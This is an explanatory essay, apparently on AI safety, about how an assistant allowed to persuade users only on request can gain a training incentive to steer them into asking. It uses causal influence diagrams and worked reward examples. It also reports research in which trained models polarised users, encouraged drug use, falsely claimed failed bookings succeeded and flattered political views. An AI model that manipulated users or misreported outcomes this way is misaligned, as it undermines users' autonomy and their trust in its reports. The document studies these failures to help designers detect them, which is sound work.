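# Induced consent in AI assistants that may influence users only on request

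## Assistants that may influence users only when asked

A request rule allows an AI assistant to try to change a user's beliefs, wishes or choices only if the user has asked it to. Under such a rule, a chatbot may try to persuade a smoker to quit if the smoker asks for that help, but must otherwise leave the subject alone. The rule has a weakness if training rewards the assistant for influence that users have asked for, because the assistant can then earn more reward by getting them to ask. An induced request is a request for influence that the user would not have made without the assistant's earlier steering.

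Suppose a man who has worked for the same firm for six years asks an assistant to tidy the layout of his CV. The assistant does so and adds that recruiters sometimes read a long stay in one job as a lack of ambition, which he had not thought of. Two messages later, he writes that he knows he ought to leave but keeps putting it off, and he asks the assistant to talk him into handing in his notice. The assistant does so, drawing on everything he has told it.

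The man had explicitly asked to be persuaded before the assistant openly began persuading him, so the assistant followed the request rule. But the rule is meant to let users decide when a machine may influence them, and the man's consent, though real, was partly the result of the assistant's earlier remark.

The remark may itself have been an unrequested attempt to influence the user, and so already a breach. But it was short, relevant to a CV and possibly true, and a rule strict enough to forbid it might also stop an assistant from mentioning that a passport is about to expire. The transcript alone does not show whether the assistant made the remark because it was relevant to the CV or because such remarks tend to lead users to make requests. To determine that, one would need to know what training rewarded.

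### Why anyone adopts a request rule

Banning all influence would be worse than allowing it on request, because a ban would forbid help that people want and have good reason to want. The smoker has already decided that she would like to stop and wants help breaking her habit. A student who asks for the best case against his own view is using persuasion to test that view. In both cases the user's own judgment comes first and the influence serves it.

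An assistant that may influence users without being asked has a different problem. It will tend to change their minds in whatever direction increases its reward, so the developer must specify which changes are good. Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, call it an "unenviable task" to write down which preferences users ought to have. Their example is a content recommendation system, which can perform well by making users' preferences more predictable instead of catering to their existing tastes. They add that for some beliefs and political views, it may be unethical to build any ranking into a system.

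A request rule spares the developer from ranking opinions or deciding whether the man should keep his job. The developer only has to establish whether he asked, which a reviewer or a program can easily check in the transcript. One drawback is that a user who would have welcomed an argument may never think to ask for one. A more serious problem is that the protection now depends entirely on whether the user asked, which the assistant can affect because it takes part in the conversation.

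### What developers have written down

The 2024 draft of OpenAI's Model Spec, the company's first public description of how it wants its models to behave, came close to a request rule. Its defaults included "Don't try to change anyone's mind". Mowshowitz reproduces this line in *On OpenAI's Model Spec*, along with OpenAI's explanation that developers and users could override the defaults. A user could therefore lift this one by asking for persuasion. OpenAI restated the aim in 2025, writing in *Sharing the latest Model Spec* that models should avoid steering users with an agenda.

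OpenAI (2025) placed a firmer limit above the defaults in the October 2025 version of the Model Spec. As a red line for all deployments, it committed not to allow the use of its models for "targeted or scaled exclusion, manipulation, for undermining human autonomy". Below the red lines, root rules outrank system messages, which outrank the developer's instructions, which outrank the user's. Guidelines rank below all of these. A user can override a guideline implicitly, but a user-level default gives way only to an explicit instruction. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec*, from March 2026, gives the example of a user who overrides a default of politeness by asking to be roasted. The company defends this deference to instructions by saying that "we value human autonomy and intellectual freedom".

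OpenAI announced the current version of its Model Spec on 29 October 2026, in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*. The document is organised around five values, including human agency, which means strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves (Newsroom America, *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values*, 2026). The closest provision on requested influence lets users and developers explicitly ask the model to adopt a particular perspective, but the model should not infer that wish merely from what it thinks the person wants to hear (Infobae, *ChatGPT ahora tiene su propio manual de ética y valores*, 2026). Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, compared the new text with the old. He found the red lines unchanged and highlighted guidance that the model should check with users who might not endorse their own request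 on reflection.

Under the order of authority in the 2025 version, an instruction has the authority of the message that contains it. When the man with the CV pleads to be talked into resigning, his plea is in a user message, so it has a user's full authority, whatever prompted it. The assistant's own messages have no authority, and the 2025 text also bars the model from letting them influence how it interprets higher rules. That stops an assistant from talking itself into a laxer interpretation, but the order of authority has no test for whether the assistant talked the user into making a request.

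The red line on manipulation and the aim of avoiding an agenda might still catch the earlier remark, if someone could show its purpose. The newer check on reflection would also catch some induced requests, but it is least reliable when the steering has been most effective, because a person whom the assistant has thoroughly worried may sincerely endorse the request when asked. The requirement of an explicit wish would not exclude the man's request, because his wish was explicit.

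Anthropic also guides its Claude models by a written set of principles, which it calls a constitution. *SpecEval* (2025) audited how closely 16 models from six developers follow such texts. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 84% on average against Claude's constitution. GPT-4.1 averaged 79% in the same audit, but scored lower on some key statements, including the one on avoiding political manipulation. Both models are now old, and OpenAI withdrew GPT-4.1 from ChatGPT in February 2026, according to its *Model Release Notes*. OpenAI still concedes that its models do not fully reflect the current Spec, as CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines* noted. A designer therefore needs a way to examine what training rewards, regardless of the written rule.

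### Causal influence diagrams

A causal influence diagram (CID) is a graph of an agent's decisions, the things they affect and the agent's reward, with arrows for causal influence. In *Agent Incentives*, Everitt, Carey and colleagues (2021) use such diagrams to predict the behaviour of systems that training has optimised for some objective. A decision node stands for something the agent chooses. A utility node stands for what training rewards, and no arrow leaves it. Every other variable is a chance node (they write "structure node"), and its value depends on the variables with arrows into it and on some randomness. An arrow into a decision node means that the agent knows that variable's value when it chooses. The arrows never form a loop.

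The running example is a content recommender, an algorithm that chooses posts to show a user and is rewarded in training for clicks. The designers want it to choose posts that suit the user's interests, without using polarising posts to turn the user into someone who clicks more predictably.

In the diagram, the user's original opinions affect a model of those opinions, which the algorithm uses to choose posts. The posts then affect the opinions the user holds after reading them, which Everitt and colleagues label "influenced user opinions". Clicks depend on both the posts and these influenced opinions.

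Nothing the algorithm does can affect the opinions the user arrived with. A variable of that kind is exogenous, and the influenced opinions, which the algorithm can affect, are endogenous. (Everitt and colleagues use the words more narrowly, as is usual in causal modelling: their exogenous variables are the unmodelled background factors that supply the randomness.)

The expression do(X=x) stands for an intervention that replaces whatever normally determines the variable X with the constant value x and leaves every other mechanism in place. This differs from observing that X equals x. Users who hold moderate opinions may have seen different posts from everyone else, or may have been moderate to begin with. Under do(opinion = moderate), a user is moderate no matter which posts they saw.

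### The test for a control incentive

An instrumental control incentive is an agent's incentive to affect a variable because doing so raises its reward. The exact definition rests on a comparison. Start from an optimal policy, that is, a way of choosing that earns the highest expected reward. Now suppose that the variable X took the value it would have had under some other decision d, while the agent's actual decision went on affecting everything else in the ordinary way. If the expected reward changes, and does so for every optimal policy, there is an instrumental control incentive on X. In symbols, where U is the total reward, c is what the agent knows when it decides, and X_d is the value of X under decision d:

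E[U(X_d) | c] ≠ E[U | c]

In an example with invented click rates, the recommender chooses between a political post, which leaves the user polarised, and an apolitical post, which leaves him moderate.

| Post shown | Click rate if the user is moderate | Click rate if the user is polarised |
|---|---|---|
| Political | 0.3 | 0.6 |
| Apolitical | 0.4 | 0.2 |

The political post polarises the user and gets a click rate of 0.6. The apolitical post keeps him moderate and gets 0.4, so the optimal policy shows the political post. The definition compares the 0.6 with the click rate if the user saw the political post but held the opinion the apolitical post would have left him with. That rate is 0.3. Since the two rates differ, the recommender has an instrumental control incentive on the user's opinion. The political post wins only because it polarises him. If he stayed moderate whatever he read,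 the apolitical post would win by 0.4 to 0.3.

A designer seldom has such a table before building the system, but Everitt and colleagues proved that the diagram alone is enough for a first answer. A diagram with one decision admits an instrumental control incentive on X if and only if a directed path runs from the decision to a utility node through X. The "only if" half of the proof is easy to follow. If no path leads from the decision to X, then X has the same value whatever the agent does. If no path leads from X to the reward, changing X does not change the reward. In both cases, the two sides of the comparison are equal.

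The other half of the proof constructs a set of numbers under which the incentive exists for any diagram with such a path. A path therefore means only that the incentive can arise, while a missing path rules it out for every set of numbers that fits the diagram. For example, if the click rates in the table were the same for a moderate and a polarised user, the recommender would gain nothing by polarising anyone.

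In the recommender's diagram, only clicks and influenced opinions lie on a path from the decision to the reward. Controlling users' original opinions would also help the recommender, since some users are easier to please than others, but its decision can't affect them. An agent has an incentive to control a variable only when doing so would be useful and the agent can affect it.

Everitt and colleagues also show how to break the path by rewarding the recommender for the clicks that a separately trained model of the user's preferences predicts, rather than for real clicks. The influenced opinions then no longer affect the reward, but the recommender is still rewarded for choosing posts that the user would like. This works only if the predictions concern the user as he was originally. Otherwise, the effect of earlier posts will re-enter the reward through the data. They suggest training the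 predictor on how many clicks each post would receive if the system offered it individually.

The method does not measure how strong an incentive is or rank incentives against each other. The designer must also know which arrows belong in the diagram, though many of them follow from the designer's own choices about the agent and its reward. Finally, the theorem covers only one decision, and a conversation contains many. To apply it, a designer can treat the choice of a whole policy as the one decision, or fix how the assistant will behave in later turns and analyse the current turn.

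The request rule restricts what an assistant may "try" to do, and it is hard to say what trying means for software. Farquhar and colleagues adopt a workable reading, on which an agent influences something intentionally if it influences it and has an incentive to do so. Side effects of pursuing something else do not count. On this reading, the remark about long stays in one post was an attempt at influence if training had given the assistant an incentive to produce the remark's effect on the man.

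### Delicate state

With the repair to the recommender, nobody had to say which opinions the user should end up with. This is most needed for what Farquhar and colleagues call delicate states, which are parts of the world that are easy to manipulate and for which a reward is hard to specify. They suggest a person's political beliefs as an example. Both conditions matter, because the designer could simply reward the right outcome if a good reward were easy to write, and an incentive to control the state would do little damage if the state were hard to manipulate.

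They distinguish five reasons why a reward may be hard to specify:

- There may be no defensible ranking of the possible states, or it may be wrong to write one into a system.
- A ranking may exist that the developer does not trust its designers to describe.
- The state may be the reward mechanism itself, so that an agent which has altered it no longer pays a penalty for the alteration.
- The law may forbid the reward, as it might for an agent that profits by moving a market price.
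- The designers may want to keep roles separate, much as a judge applies the law without regard to the political consequences.

The first two matter most for the beliefs and wishes of someone talking to an assistant. Leaving such a state out of the reward is also not enough. The recommender's reward was based on clicks, not opinions, but an incentive to change opinions still arose because clicks depended on them.

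For these cases, Farquhar and colleagues propose training with a path-specific objective, which counts only the effects of an action that reach the reward along permitted causal paths. This removes the agent's reason to control the delicate state, but the agent may still change it by accident. They therefore also require the state to be stable, meaning that influence without a motive is unlikely to do harm. They compare such a state to a puzzle box, which comes apart when pressed in the right way in the right places but survives careless handling.

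They hypothesize that political beliefs are fairly stable in this sense, because most people can think critically and are influenced from many directions. Proving that any given state is stable remains an open problem. The hypothesis also seems less likely to hold for someone who asks one assistant most of his questions, since the influences on him come from fewer directions.

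## Putting the user's request in the causal diagram

In the recommender's diagram, the variable that needed protecting was the user's opinions. A request rule adds a second, the request node R, which records whether the user has asked to be influenced. An assistant can have an incentive to bring about requests only if its replies can affect R, so the analysis depends on one arrow, from the assistant's replies to R, which is easy to leave out.

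A conversation with two replies is enough to show the problem. The assistant writes a first reply, A1. The user then either asks for influence or does not, which sets R. The assistant's second reply, A2, can change what the user believes, B. U is the reward given in training. In the case of the man with the CV, A1 contains the remark about long stays in one job, R is his plea to be talked into resigning, A2 is the persuasion that follows, and B is his opinion about leaving. His opening message comes before A1, and both diagrams take it as given.

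### Two diagrams of one conversation

The two diagrams have these arrows in common:

- A1 → A2 and R → A2, since the assistant can read its own first reply and the user's answer before it writes again.
- A2 → B, since a persuasive reply can change the user's mind.
- B → U, since training rewards the assistant when requested persuasion succeeds.
- A1 → U and A2 → U, since training also rewards each reply for its general quality.
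- R → U, since the scorer checks whether the user asked before giving credit for persuasion.

In the first diagram, no arrow runs from A1 to R. Whether the user asks depends only on things the assistant can't influence, such as what he had in mind when he opened the conversation, so R is exogenous. The second diagram adds the arrow A1 → R, which makes R endogenous.

The graphical test covers only one decision, so the analysis has to fix the assistant's later behaviour first. For later steps, Farquhar and colleagues assume the policy the agent currently expects to follow. The second reply then becomes a chance node that depends on A1 and R in a fixed way, leaving A1 as the only decision.

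In the first diagram, the arrows from A1 lead to A2, B and U, but never to R. The assistant therefore cannot have a control incentive on the request, whatever numbers are chosen. Even if more requests would greatly raise its reward, its replies cannot produce them. In the second diagram, the path A1 → R → U exists, so the diagram admits the incentive. Everitt and colleagues do not discuss requests, but both results follow from their definitions and theorem.

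The incentive applies only to the first reply. By the time the assistant writes A2, the user has already asked or not, so no arrow leads from A2 to R. A reviewer who reads only a persuasive reply and the request for it may find nothing wrong, because the steering happened earlier.

### Why the first diagram is tempting

For a single reply, the first diagram is correct, because the prompt comes first and the reply cannot change it.

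Much of the theory of training starts from this case. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) strengthens the replies that score well on a model of human preferences. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) describes a common framing of RLHF as a "bandit" problem, in which the prompt is the context, the whole response is the action, and there is no transition function to specify how the action changes what happens next. *One Framework to Rule Them All* (2025) states that reinforcement learning reduces to a bandit problem if actions have no effect on the next state. Leaving out the arrow from A1 to R makes the same assumption, that A1 has no effect on the request.

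Developers can extend the same framing to conversations. The simplest method, as *Regressing the Relative Future* (Gao, Zhan et al., 2024) explains, is to treat all the earlier turns of a stored conversation as one long context and train only the last reply. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (Baldo, Farinhas et al., 2026) describes a clinical counselling model trained this way, with prompts drawn from a dataset of 10,000 conversation samples and the model writing the next reply to the patient. If a stored conversation contains a request, the reply being trained cannot have caused it, so the first diagram describes this kind of training accurately.

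In a live conversation, the user's second message responds to what the assistant has just written. Gao and colleagues write this dependence as x₂ ~ T(· | x₁, y₁), where the second message x₂ is drawn from a probability distribution T that depends on the first message x₁ and the first reply y₁. Since the request is part of the second message, this formula implies an arrow from the first reply (A1) to the request (R). They also point out that a model trained on other models' conversation histories will, once in use, have to respond to histories that its own replies have shaped.

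A new session does not necessarily restore the first diagram, even though the user again types first. He remembers earlier sessions, and an assistant with memory also keeps notes from them. The assistant's remark on Monday that long stays look bad can lead to a request from the user on Thursday. If the reward covers both sessions, the diagram still has a path from the remark through the request to the reward.

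Kasirzadeh and Evans (2023), in *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*, corrected a similar omission in diagrams of recommenders. A naive diagram contains only what the system records. They imagine two students, Alice and Bob, who have both clicked on the same three articles about student politics. Alice is interested in politics, while Bob clicked because his friends were in the cover photos. The system's records of the two are identical, yet Alice is more likely to click on an article about federal politics. Kasirzadeh and Evans therefore added a variable for the user's unrecorded interests, with an arrow into it from the previous recommendation. These interests may depend on their values at every earlier step, so a recommendation can affect the reward long afterwards. (They call the variable exogenous because it lies outside the system's records, but the system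 can affect it, so in the sense that matters for incentives it is endogenous.)

Training on whole conversations brings the missing arrow into the training process. The survey *Beyond Single-Turn* (2025) describes how researchers have extended preference training from single responses to entire conversations. Gao and colleagues give the reward at the end, based on the full exchange. *Iterative Policy Optimization* (2025) lets the reward depend on the user's next message, or on an outcome the user reveals later, such as a purchase. Baldo and colleagues also trained their counselling model over several turns with a simulated user, so their project used both kinds of training.

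Farquhar and colleagues stress that finding an agent's incentives requires the diagram of the problem that training optimised it to solve. An assistant that learned only from stored histories may still provoke requests when people use it, but only as a side effect. If it learned from whole conversations, the second diagram applies and it may have an incentive to provoke requests. A designer therefore needs to know how the assistant was trained as well as how it behaves.

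Developers also have good reasons to want the arrow. Gao and colleagues argue that language models struggle to ask clarifying questions because they are trained on single turns. A clarifying question is valuable because of what the user writes next, so training that ignores the next message cannot credit the question for it. In their tests with a simulated user, an 8-billion-parameter model trained on whole conversations outperformed a 70-billion-parameter model on long dialogues. Such training can teach an assistant to ask which job a CV is for, but it can also teach it to worry the man about his career.

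### A reward that never mentions the request

A designer might hope to solve the problem by deleting the arrow R → U, so that the scorer no longer looks at whether the user asked. The reward could, for example, depend only on whether a smoker has quit. The incentive would survive, because the second diagram still contains this path:

A1 → R → A2 → B → U

The first reply makes a request (R) more likely. If the user makes one, the assistant's policy is to persuade in the second reply (A2). The persuasion changes the user's belief, and the assistant is rewarded for that change. R lies on this path, so by the theorem the diagram still admits a control incentive on R. The path depends on the assistant following the request rule, because if it ignored requests when writing A2, R would not affect the reward by this route.

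Farquhar and colleagues give an example of an action that is rewarded only through a later one. An agent has to reach an ice-cream cone before it melts, and a person is blocking the short way. Taking the long way gives a reward of 1. Pushing the person into the river gives no reward in itself, but it opens the short way, which gives a reward of 10. An ordinary agent learns to push the person. Similarly, training can favour a reply that leads the user to ask for persuasion, even if that reply gets no reward when scored alone.

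Protecting the user's belief B, the delicate state, doesn't solve the problem either. The designer can't forbid all influence on B without also forbidding the persuasion that users have asked for. A narrower rule might stop only the first reply from changing the user's opinion, but the assistant could still write, "Would you like me to make the case for leaving?" This offer contains no argument and may leave the man's opinion of his job unchanged, yet he may say yes. The offer affects R directly, and the rule then permits the rest of the path.

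Even if the designer removes the belief B from the reward altogether, the path A1 → R → A2 → U remains. It can give the assistant an incentive to influence the request R if requested persuasion increases the reward in some other way, such as through higher ratings or longer conversations. The diagram does not distinguish a welcome offer from a manipulative one, since both affect R.

### A worked example

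In this invented example, ordinary help in the second reply scores 2, and persuasion that the user has asked for scores 10. The assistant follows the request rule, so it persuades only users who ask. It can start with a neutral opening, after which 10% of users ask for persuasion, or a leading opening, after which 60% ask. The leading opening lowers the total score by 0.5, perhaps because it makes the first reply slightly worse.

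Suppose an analyst uses the first diagram and treats R as exogenous, with 10% of users asking whatever the assistant writes. The expected rewards are:

- Neutral: 0.1 × 10 + 0.9 × 2 = 2.8
- Leading: 0.1 × 10 + 0.9 × 2 − 0.5 = 2.3

The leading opening only adds a cost, so the analyst would expect training to discourage it. With the arrow from A1 to R in place, the share of users who ask depends on the opening:

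- Neutral: 0.1 × 10 + 0.9 × 2 = 2.8
- Leading: 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 2 − 0.5 = 6.3

The leading opening now wins by 3.5. The analyst with the first diagram would have predicted the opposite of what training favours.

The numbers also satisfy the full definition of a control incentive. The optimal policy is to use the leading opening, which earns 6.3. If the assistant kept that opening but R took the value it would have had after a neutral one, the expected reward would be 2.3. Because the two amounts differ, the assistant has an instrumental control incentive on the request.

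More generally, a leading opening pays when

(p_leading − p_neutral) × (V_asked − V_unasked) > c

where p is the share of users who ask after each opening, V is the value of the second reply with or without a request, and c is the cost of the leading opening. Here the left side is 0.5 × 8 = 4, far above the cost of 0.5. At that cost, an opening would pay as soon as it raised the share of users who ask by more than 6.25 percentage points. So a weak effect on requests could be enough, as long as requested persuasion earned much more than ordinary help.

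### How the rule makes requests valuable

A request is worth 8 to the assistant in this example, the difference between 10 and 2. The rule itself can create this gap. Suppose that successful persuasion would earn 10 whether or not the user had asked for it. The reward for each opening then depends on what the developer allows:

| What the developer allows | Neutral opening | Leading opening |
|---|---|---|
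| Influence on any user | 10 | 9.5 |
| No influence at all | 2 | 1.5 |
| Influence only on request | 2.8 | 6.3 |

With no restriction, the assistant persuades everyone, so it gains nothing by getting them to ask first. Under a total ban, a request is useless because the assistant must refuse it. The leading opening benefits the assistant only under the request rule, where a request raises the value of a reply from 2 to 10.

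The request rule is still no worse than having no rule. An unrestricted assistant would have an incentive to control users' beliefs directly, and in this example it would persuade all of them. Under the request rule it persuades 60%. With a neutral opening it would persuade only 10%, so most of the users it persuades would not have asked if the opening had been neutral.

The assumption that unrequested persuasion would earn the full 10 is also generous. People who didn't ask for persuasion may resist it or give it a low rating. If it earned only 7, a request would be worth 3 even without the rule, and the rule would raise its value to 8.

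### Incentive and intention

A diagram can show only that an incentive is possible. To claim that a particular assistant has that incentive, we also need to know that its replies change how often users ask and that requests change its reward. In this example, the assistant would have no incentive on R if the leading opening left the share of users who ask at 10%.

Even an optimal agent with an incentive need not act on it. Suppose the penalty for the leading opening were 5 instead of 0.5. Its reward would then be 1.8, so the best choice would be the neutral opening, with a reward of 2.8. The assistant would still have a control incentive on R by the formal definition, since a neutral opening that somehow led 60% of users to ask would have a reward of 6.8. The incentive exists because control over requests would change the reward, even though the penalty for the available way of getting that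 control is too large in this case.

A real agent may also fail to learn the best policy. Kasirzadeh and Evans therefore distinguish between manipulation a recommender could learn and manipulation it has learned to exploit. A recommender exploits manipulation if, in some situation, its recommendation differs from the one it would have made had it been trained the same way in a world where recommendations did not affect users' preferences. By the same standard, an assistant that learned the leading opening in the worked example would be exploiting its effect on requests, because without the arrow from A1 to R it would have learned the neutral opening.

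Kasirzadeh and Evans tested this in a simulation in which a learning algorithm made 30 recommendations in a row to each of five artificial users. It first showed left-wing users centrist and left-wing posts to learn their preferences. It then showed them mainly right-wing posts, which they seldom clicked but which made them more likely to click on left-wing posts later. The algorithm exploited every user except the centrist in this way. The result shows that a standard algorithm can learn to give up clicks early on to get more later from a user it has changed. It does not show that real users would react in the same way, because Kasirzadeh and Evans built the polarising effect into the simulation.

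Farquhar and colleagues required only influence combined with an incentive. For an agent to intend the result, Ward, MacDermott and colleagues (2024), in *The Reasons that Agents Act*, also require the outcome to be part of the reason for the agent's choice. Roughly, an agent intends an outcome of its action if some alternative action would have been at least as good for it, had that alternative been guaranteed to bring about the same outcome. To exclude side effects, the full definition also requires the guarantee to cover no more than is needed to make the alternative as good.

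Suppose that in the worked example, 10% of users ask after either opening, 50% ask only after the leading one, and 40% never ask. The assistant chooses the leading opening and earns 6.3. If the 50% were guaranteed to ask after the neutral opening too, that opening would earn 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 2 = 6.8. That is at least as good, so under this definition the assistant intends the requests of the 50%, which are the induced ones. It does not intend those of the 10%, because an agent cannot intend an outcome that would occur whatever it did, as Ward and colleagues prove.

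The definition leads to a different conclusion when the leading opening carries a penalty of 5. The assistant then chooses the neutral opening and induces no requests, so it intends none, although it still has a control incentive on R. Ward and colleagues show that the same graphical test applies to both intention and control incentives, so a designer cannot tell from the diagram alone whether an assistant with a control incentive also intends the result.

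An assistant can also induce requests without intending to, for instance if the remark to the man with the CV was only a side effect of training for relevance. To infer intention from behaviour, Ward and colleagues propose guaranteeing the outcome and checking whether the agent changes its behaviour. They told GPT-4, now an old model, to get a user to say "banana". When the user asked what to have for breakfast, the model hinted at a long yellow fruit. When the user suggested a banana, it agreed. When he suggested an apple, it kept hinting, which is evidence that it intended the word "banana" and not "apple". The same test for an assistant under a request rule would compare its openings when the user has already asked for persuasion with its openings when he has not.

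A change in behaviour is not always good evidence of intent. In another of their examples, GPT-4 translated French instructions for making the explosive C-4, but refused when the user added that he already knew how to make it. Read naively, this implies that the model had intended to teach him to make explosives. But the added sentence may have revealed what the instructions were for, or made the model give more weight to avoiding harm. A request for persuasion can likewise change more than R, since it also tells the assistant what the user is worried about. Ward and colleagues add that their definition assumes an agent that adapts well to changes in its environment, and that it is unclear how far language models do.

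## Checking whether training rewards an induced request

In the worked example, training favored the leading opening because it credited that opening with the request that followed. Before testing the finished assistant, a designer can usually tell whether a real training set-up gives that credit by reading the training code and data. The answer depends on what the score is for, how far back in the conversation it applies, who supplies it, and whether the user in training can respond to the assistant.

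### Scores for replies and scores for conversations

An evaluator who rates a reply before the user answers doesn't know whether a request will follow, so the rating can't depend on the request unless the evaluator tries to predict it. A score for the whole conversation does depend on the request, because the conversation includes both the request and the persuasion that followed.

*Beyond Single-Turn* describes a project that adapted direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of better and worse outputs, and Kahneman-Tversky Optimization (KTO), which needs only separate examples labelled good or bad. A reward model judged complete chains of reasoning about mathematics problems, and training favoured the better ones. This makes sense for mathematics, because an early step in a proof is good if it leads to the right answer. Under a request rule, the same scoring rewards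 an early remark if it leads to a request and the persuasion then succeeds.

### How far a later score travels back

Scoring each reply separately is not enough to prevent this. Ordinary reinforcement learning chooses each action to maximise its own reward plus the rewards that come later, usually multiplied by a discount factor γ between 0 and 1. For a conversation with two replies, the first reply is trained to maximise

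r₁ + γ × r₂

where r₁ and r₂ are the scores of the two replies. In the worked example, r₁ is 0 for the neutral opening and −0.5 for the leading one. The second reply scores 2.8 on average after a neutral opening and 6.8 after a leading one. The credit that each opening receives therefore depends on γ:

| Discount factor γ | Neutral opening | Leading opening |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | −0.5 |
| 0.1 | 0.28 | 0.18 |
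| 0.5 | 1.4 | 2.9 |
| 1 | 2.8 | 6.3 |

The leading opening earns more reward when γ exceeds 0.125. Longer conversations strengthen the incentive to use it if one request allows the assistant to persuade in every later reply. With γ at 1 and one later reply, a leading opening earns more only if it raises the share of users who ask by more than 6.25 percentage points. With five later replies, each worth 8 more after a request, that threshold falls to 1.25 points.

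It can be hard to see from the code which replies get credit for a rating. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) let a model talk to simulated users and combined the ratings of its replies into one score per conversation. They selected the best and worst sixteenth of the conversations. For KTO training, they used every reply in the best conversations as a positive example and every reply in the worst as a negative one, with the conversation up to that point as context.

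The update handles one reply at a time, but an opening reply counts as a positive example when the whole conversation went well, including anything the user asked for afterwards. Training on stored conversations can therefore reward induced requests too, if the label on an early reply reflects what came after it. A designer who inspected only the update step might miss this and conclude that the training was single-turn.

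### Ratings from a user whose judgment has changed

If the reward comes from the user's own approval, the man with the CV may rate the persuasion highly because he has come to want it, though he would have rated it badly at the start.

Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) model this situation in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*. Reinforcement learning theory usually assumes one fixed reward function, which assigns a number to each action in each state of the world. Their model adds the person's cognitive state, θ, which includes preferences, beliefs, emotions and anything else that affects how he evaluates the AI's actions. Each cognitive state has its own reward function R_θ, and the AI's actions can change the person's cognitive state. Carroll and colleagues call this model a dynamic reward Markov decision process.

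With changing reward functions, a designer has to choose which one should judge each step. If users rate each step as it happens, training maximises what Carroll and colleagues call real-time reward:

R_θ₀(step 0) + R_θ₁(step 1) + R_θ₂(step 2) + …

Under this objective, each step is judged by the person as he is at that step. They argue that recommender systems trained by reinforcement learning on clicks implicitly have this objective. An assistant trained on the sum of the ratings a user gives after each reply would have it too.

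In their main example, a system can expose a user called Bob to conspiracy theories. Bob initially values this at −100. The exposure turns him into a conspiracy theorist, who values each further exposure at +100. If the system does nothing for a step, he returns to his original state. Suppose that doing nothing is worth 0, which fits the break-even point they report. Over H steps of constant exposure, the real-time reward is

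−100 + 100 × (H − 1) = 100 × (H − 2)

| Steps of exposure | Total by Bob's judgment at each step | Total by Bob's original judgment |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −100 | −100 |
| 2 | 0 | −200 |
| 3 | 100 | −300 |
| 10 | 800 | −1,000 |

Influence starts to bring a net gain in reward at the third step, and after that the gain grows with the horizon, which is the number of steps over which training adds up reward. Bob's ratings are sincere throughout, so checking whether users mean their praise would not reveal the problem.

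We can't tell from the numbers alone which Bob's judgment should count. Carroll and colleagues point out that the same numbers could fit a story in which the influence seems desirable, such as a man who hates his first few runs and then comes to love running. A request rule is supposed to help because a person who asks for influence has said in advance that he wants it. An induced request doesn't help, since the system has already affected the judgment behind it.

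Carroll and colleagues also prove a more general result about long horizons. It covers a finite setting with two cognitive states. The person starts in the first and moves to the second only if the AI takes a particular action, which always causes the move and cannot be undone. Suppose the average reward per step available after the move exceeds the best long-run average without it, by any fixed margin. Then, for a long enough horizon, every policy that maximises real-time reward will influence the person, because any reward lost in making the move is lost only once, while the gain recurs at every later step.

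The theorem doesn't cover Bob because he reverts when left alone, although the arithmetic in his case is similar. It also may not cover a user who can withdraw a request. Nor does it specify how long the horizon must be, so a designer with figures for a particular assistant should do the calculation directly.

### Why a horizon of one step is no guarantee

Shortening the horizon can help in two ways. If a kind of influence takes several steps, an agent trained over fewer steps can't learn to carry it out as a plan. And if influence lowers reward now but raises it later, a short horizon may leave out the later gain. In Bob's case, training over one step would count only the −100.

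A short horizon can also hide later losses in reward. In another example from Carroll and colleagues, a recommender can show a user clickbait, which increases the immediate reward but lowers later rewards because the user becomes disillusioned with the recommendations. With a horizon of one, the best policy is to show clickbait every time, while a system with a longer horizon would avoid it. Carroll and colleagues note that avoiding clickbait was one of YouTube's reasons for exploring longer horizons.

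If the man finds an opening that alarms him about his career insightful and rates it highly on the spot, single-reply training will reward it, even though later scores don't count toward it. Requests would then follow as a side effect. A longer horizon might discourage such openings if it included his regret six months after resigning, but one that ended with the conversation would count the benefit of the request but not the regret. A medium horizon may therefore be worse for a request rule than a very short or very long one.

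### Real, simulated and absent users

An assistant trained only on the next reply in stored conversations cannot learn that an opening leads to a request. This protection weakens if the developer regularly collects new conversations with the latest assistant and labels early replies by how the conversations ended. Openings that led to well-rated requests will then become more common with each round of training.

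With simulated users, the incentive to induce requests depends on how the simulator decides to ask. If a script makes the request at a fixed turn, there is no arrow from the assistant's first reply to the request node. A language model playing the user will usually respond to what the assistant writes, so the arrow is present, but its strength depends on the simulator. *PersonaForge* (2026) analysed sessions between users and AI agents, found that users explicitly pointed out errors in 38.7% of the multi-turn sessions, and warns against simulators that default to wordy and overly cooperative dialogue. A simulated user who accepts almost every offer would exaggerate the reward that leading openings would earn with real people, while an unusually stubborn one would hide the incentive to use them. Before training, a designer can give the simulator a set of neutral and leading openings and count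 the requests that follow each.

Using real users removes the doubt about the simulator, but real users differ from each other, and the assistant may be able to tell them apart. Williams and colleagues note that a model usually knows nothing about the paid annotator who will judge its reply, so it can exploit only weaknesses that many annotators share. When the user gives the rating, the model can adapt to that user's weaknesses.

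### What training on user approval taught a model

Williams and colleagues tested this with four kinds of conversation, using about 128,000 starting prompts. Their main model was Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model that had already been through safety training and is now old.

- In the therapy conversations, users described a harmful temptation, such as gambling or drug use, and some gave high ratings to replies that encouraged it.
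- In the booking conversations, the booking tool failed, but the user could not see the error and tended to give a bad rating if the assistant mentioned it.
- In the advice conversations, users were unsure whether to try something harmful. If they did, they had a good experience and often rated later replies more highly.
- In the political conversations, users revealed their opinions in their questions and rewarded agreement.

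The therapy and political conversations had one step each, and the other two types had two steps each. Language models played the users and rated replies from 1 to 10. Training repeated the loop described above until the ratings stopped rising.

Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds of training. The model encouraged drug use and theft, claimed that failed bookings had succeeded, and agreed with extreme political views. In the advice conversations, it learned to leave out the drawbacks of the harmful option, which made users much more likely to choose it. The same types of behaviour appeared in Gemma-2 models with up to 27 billion parameters.

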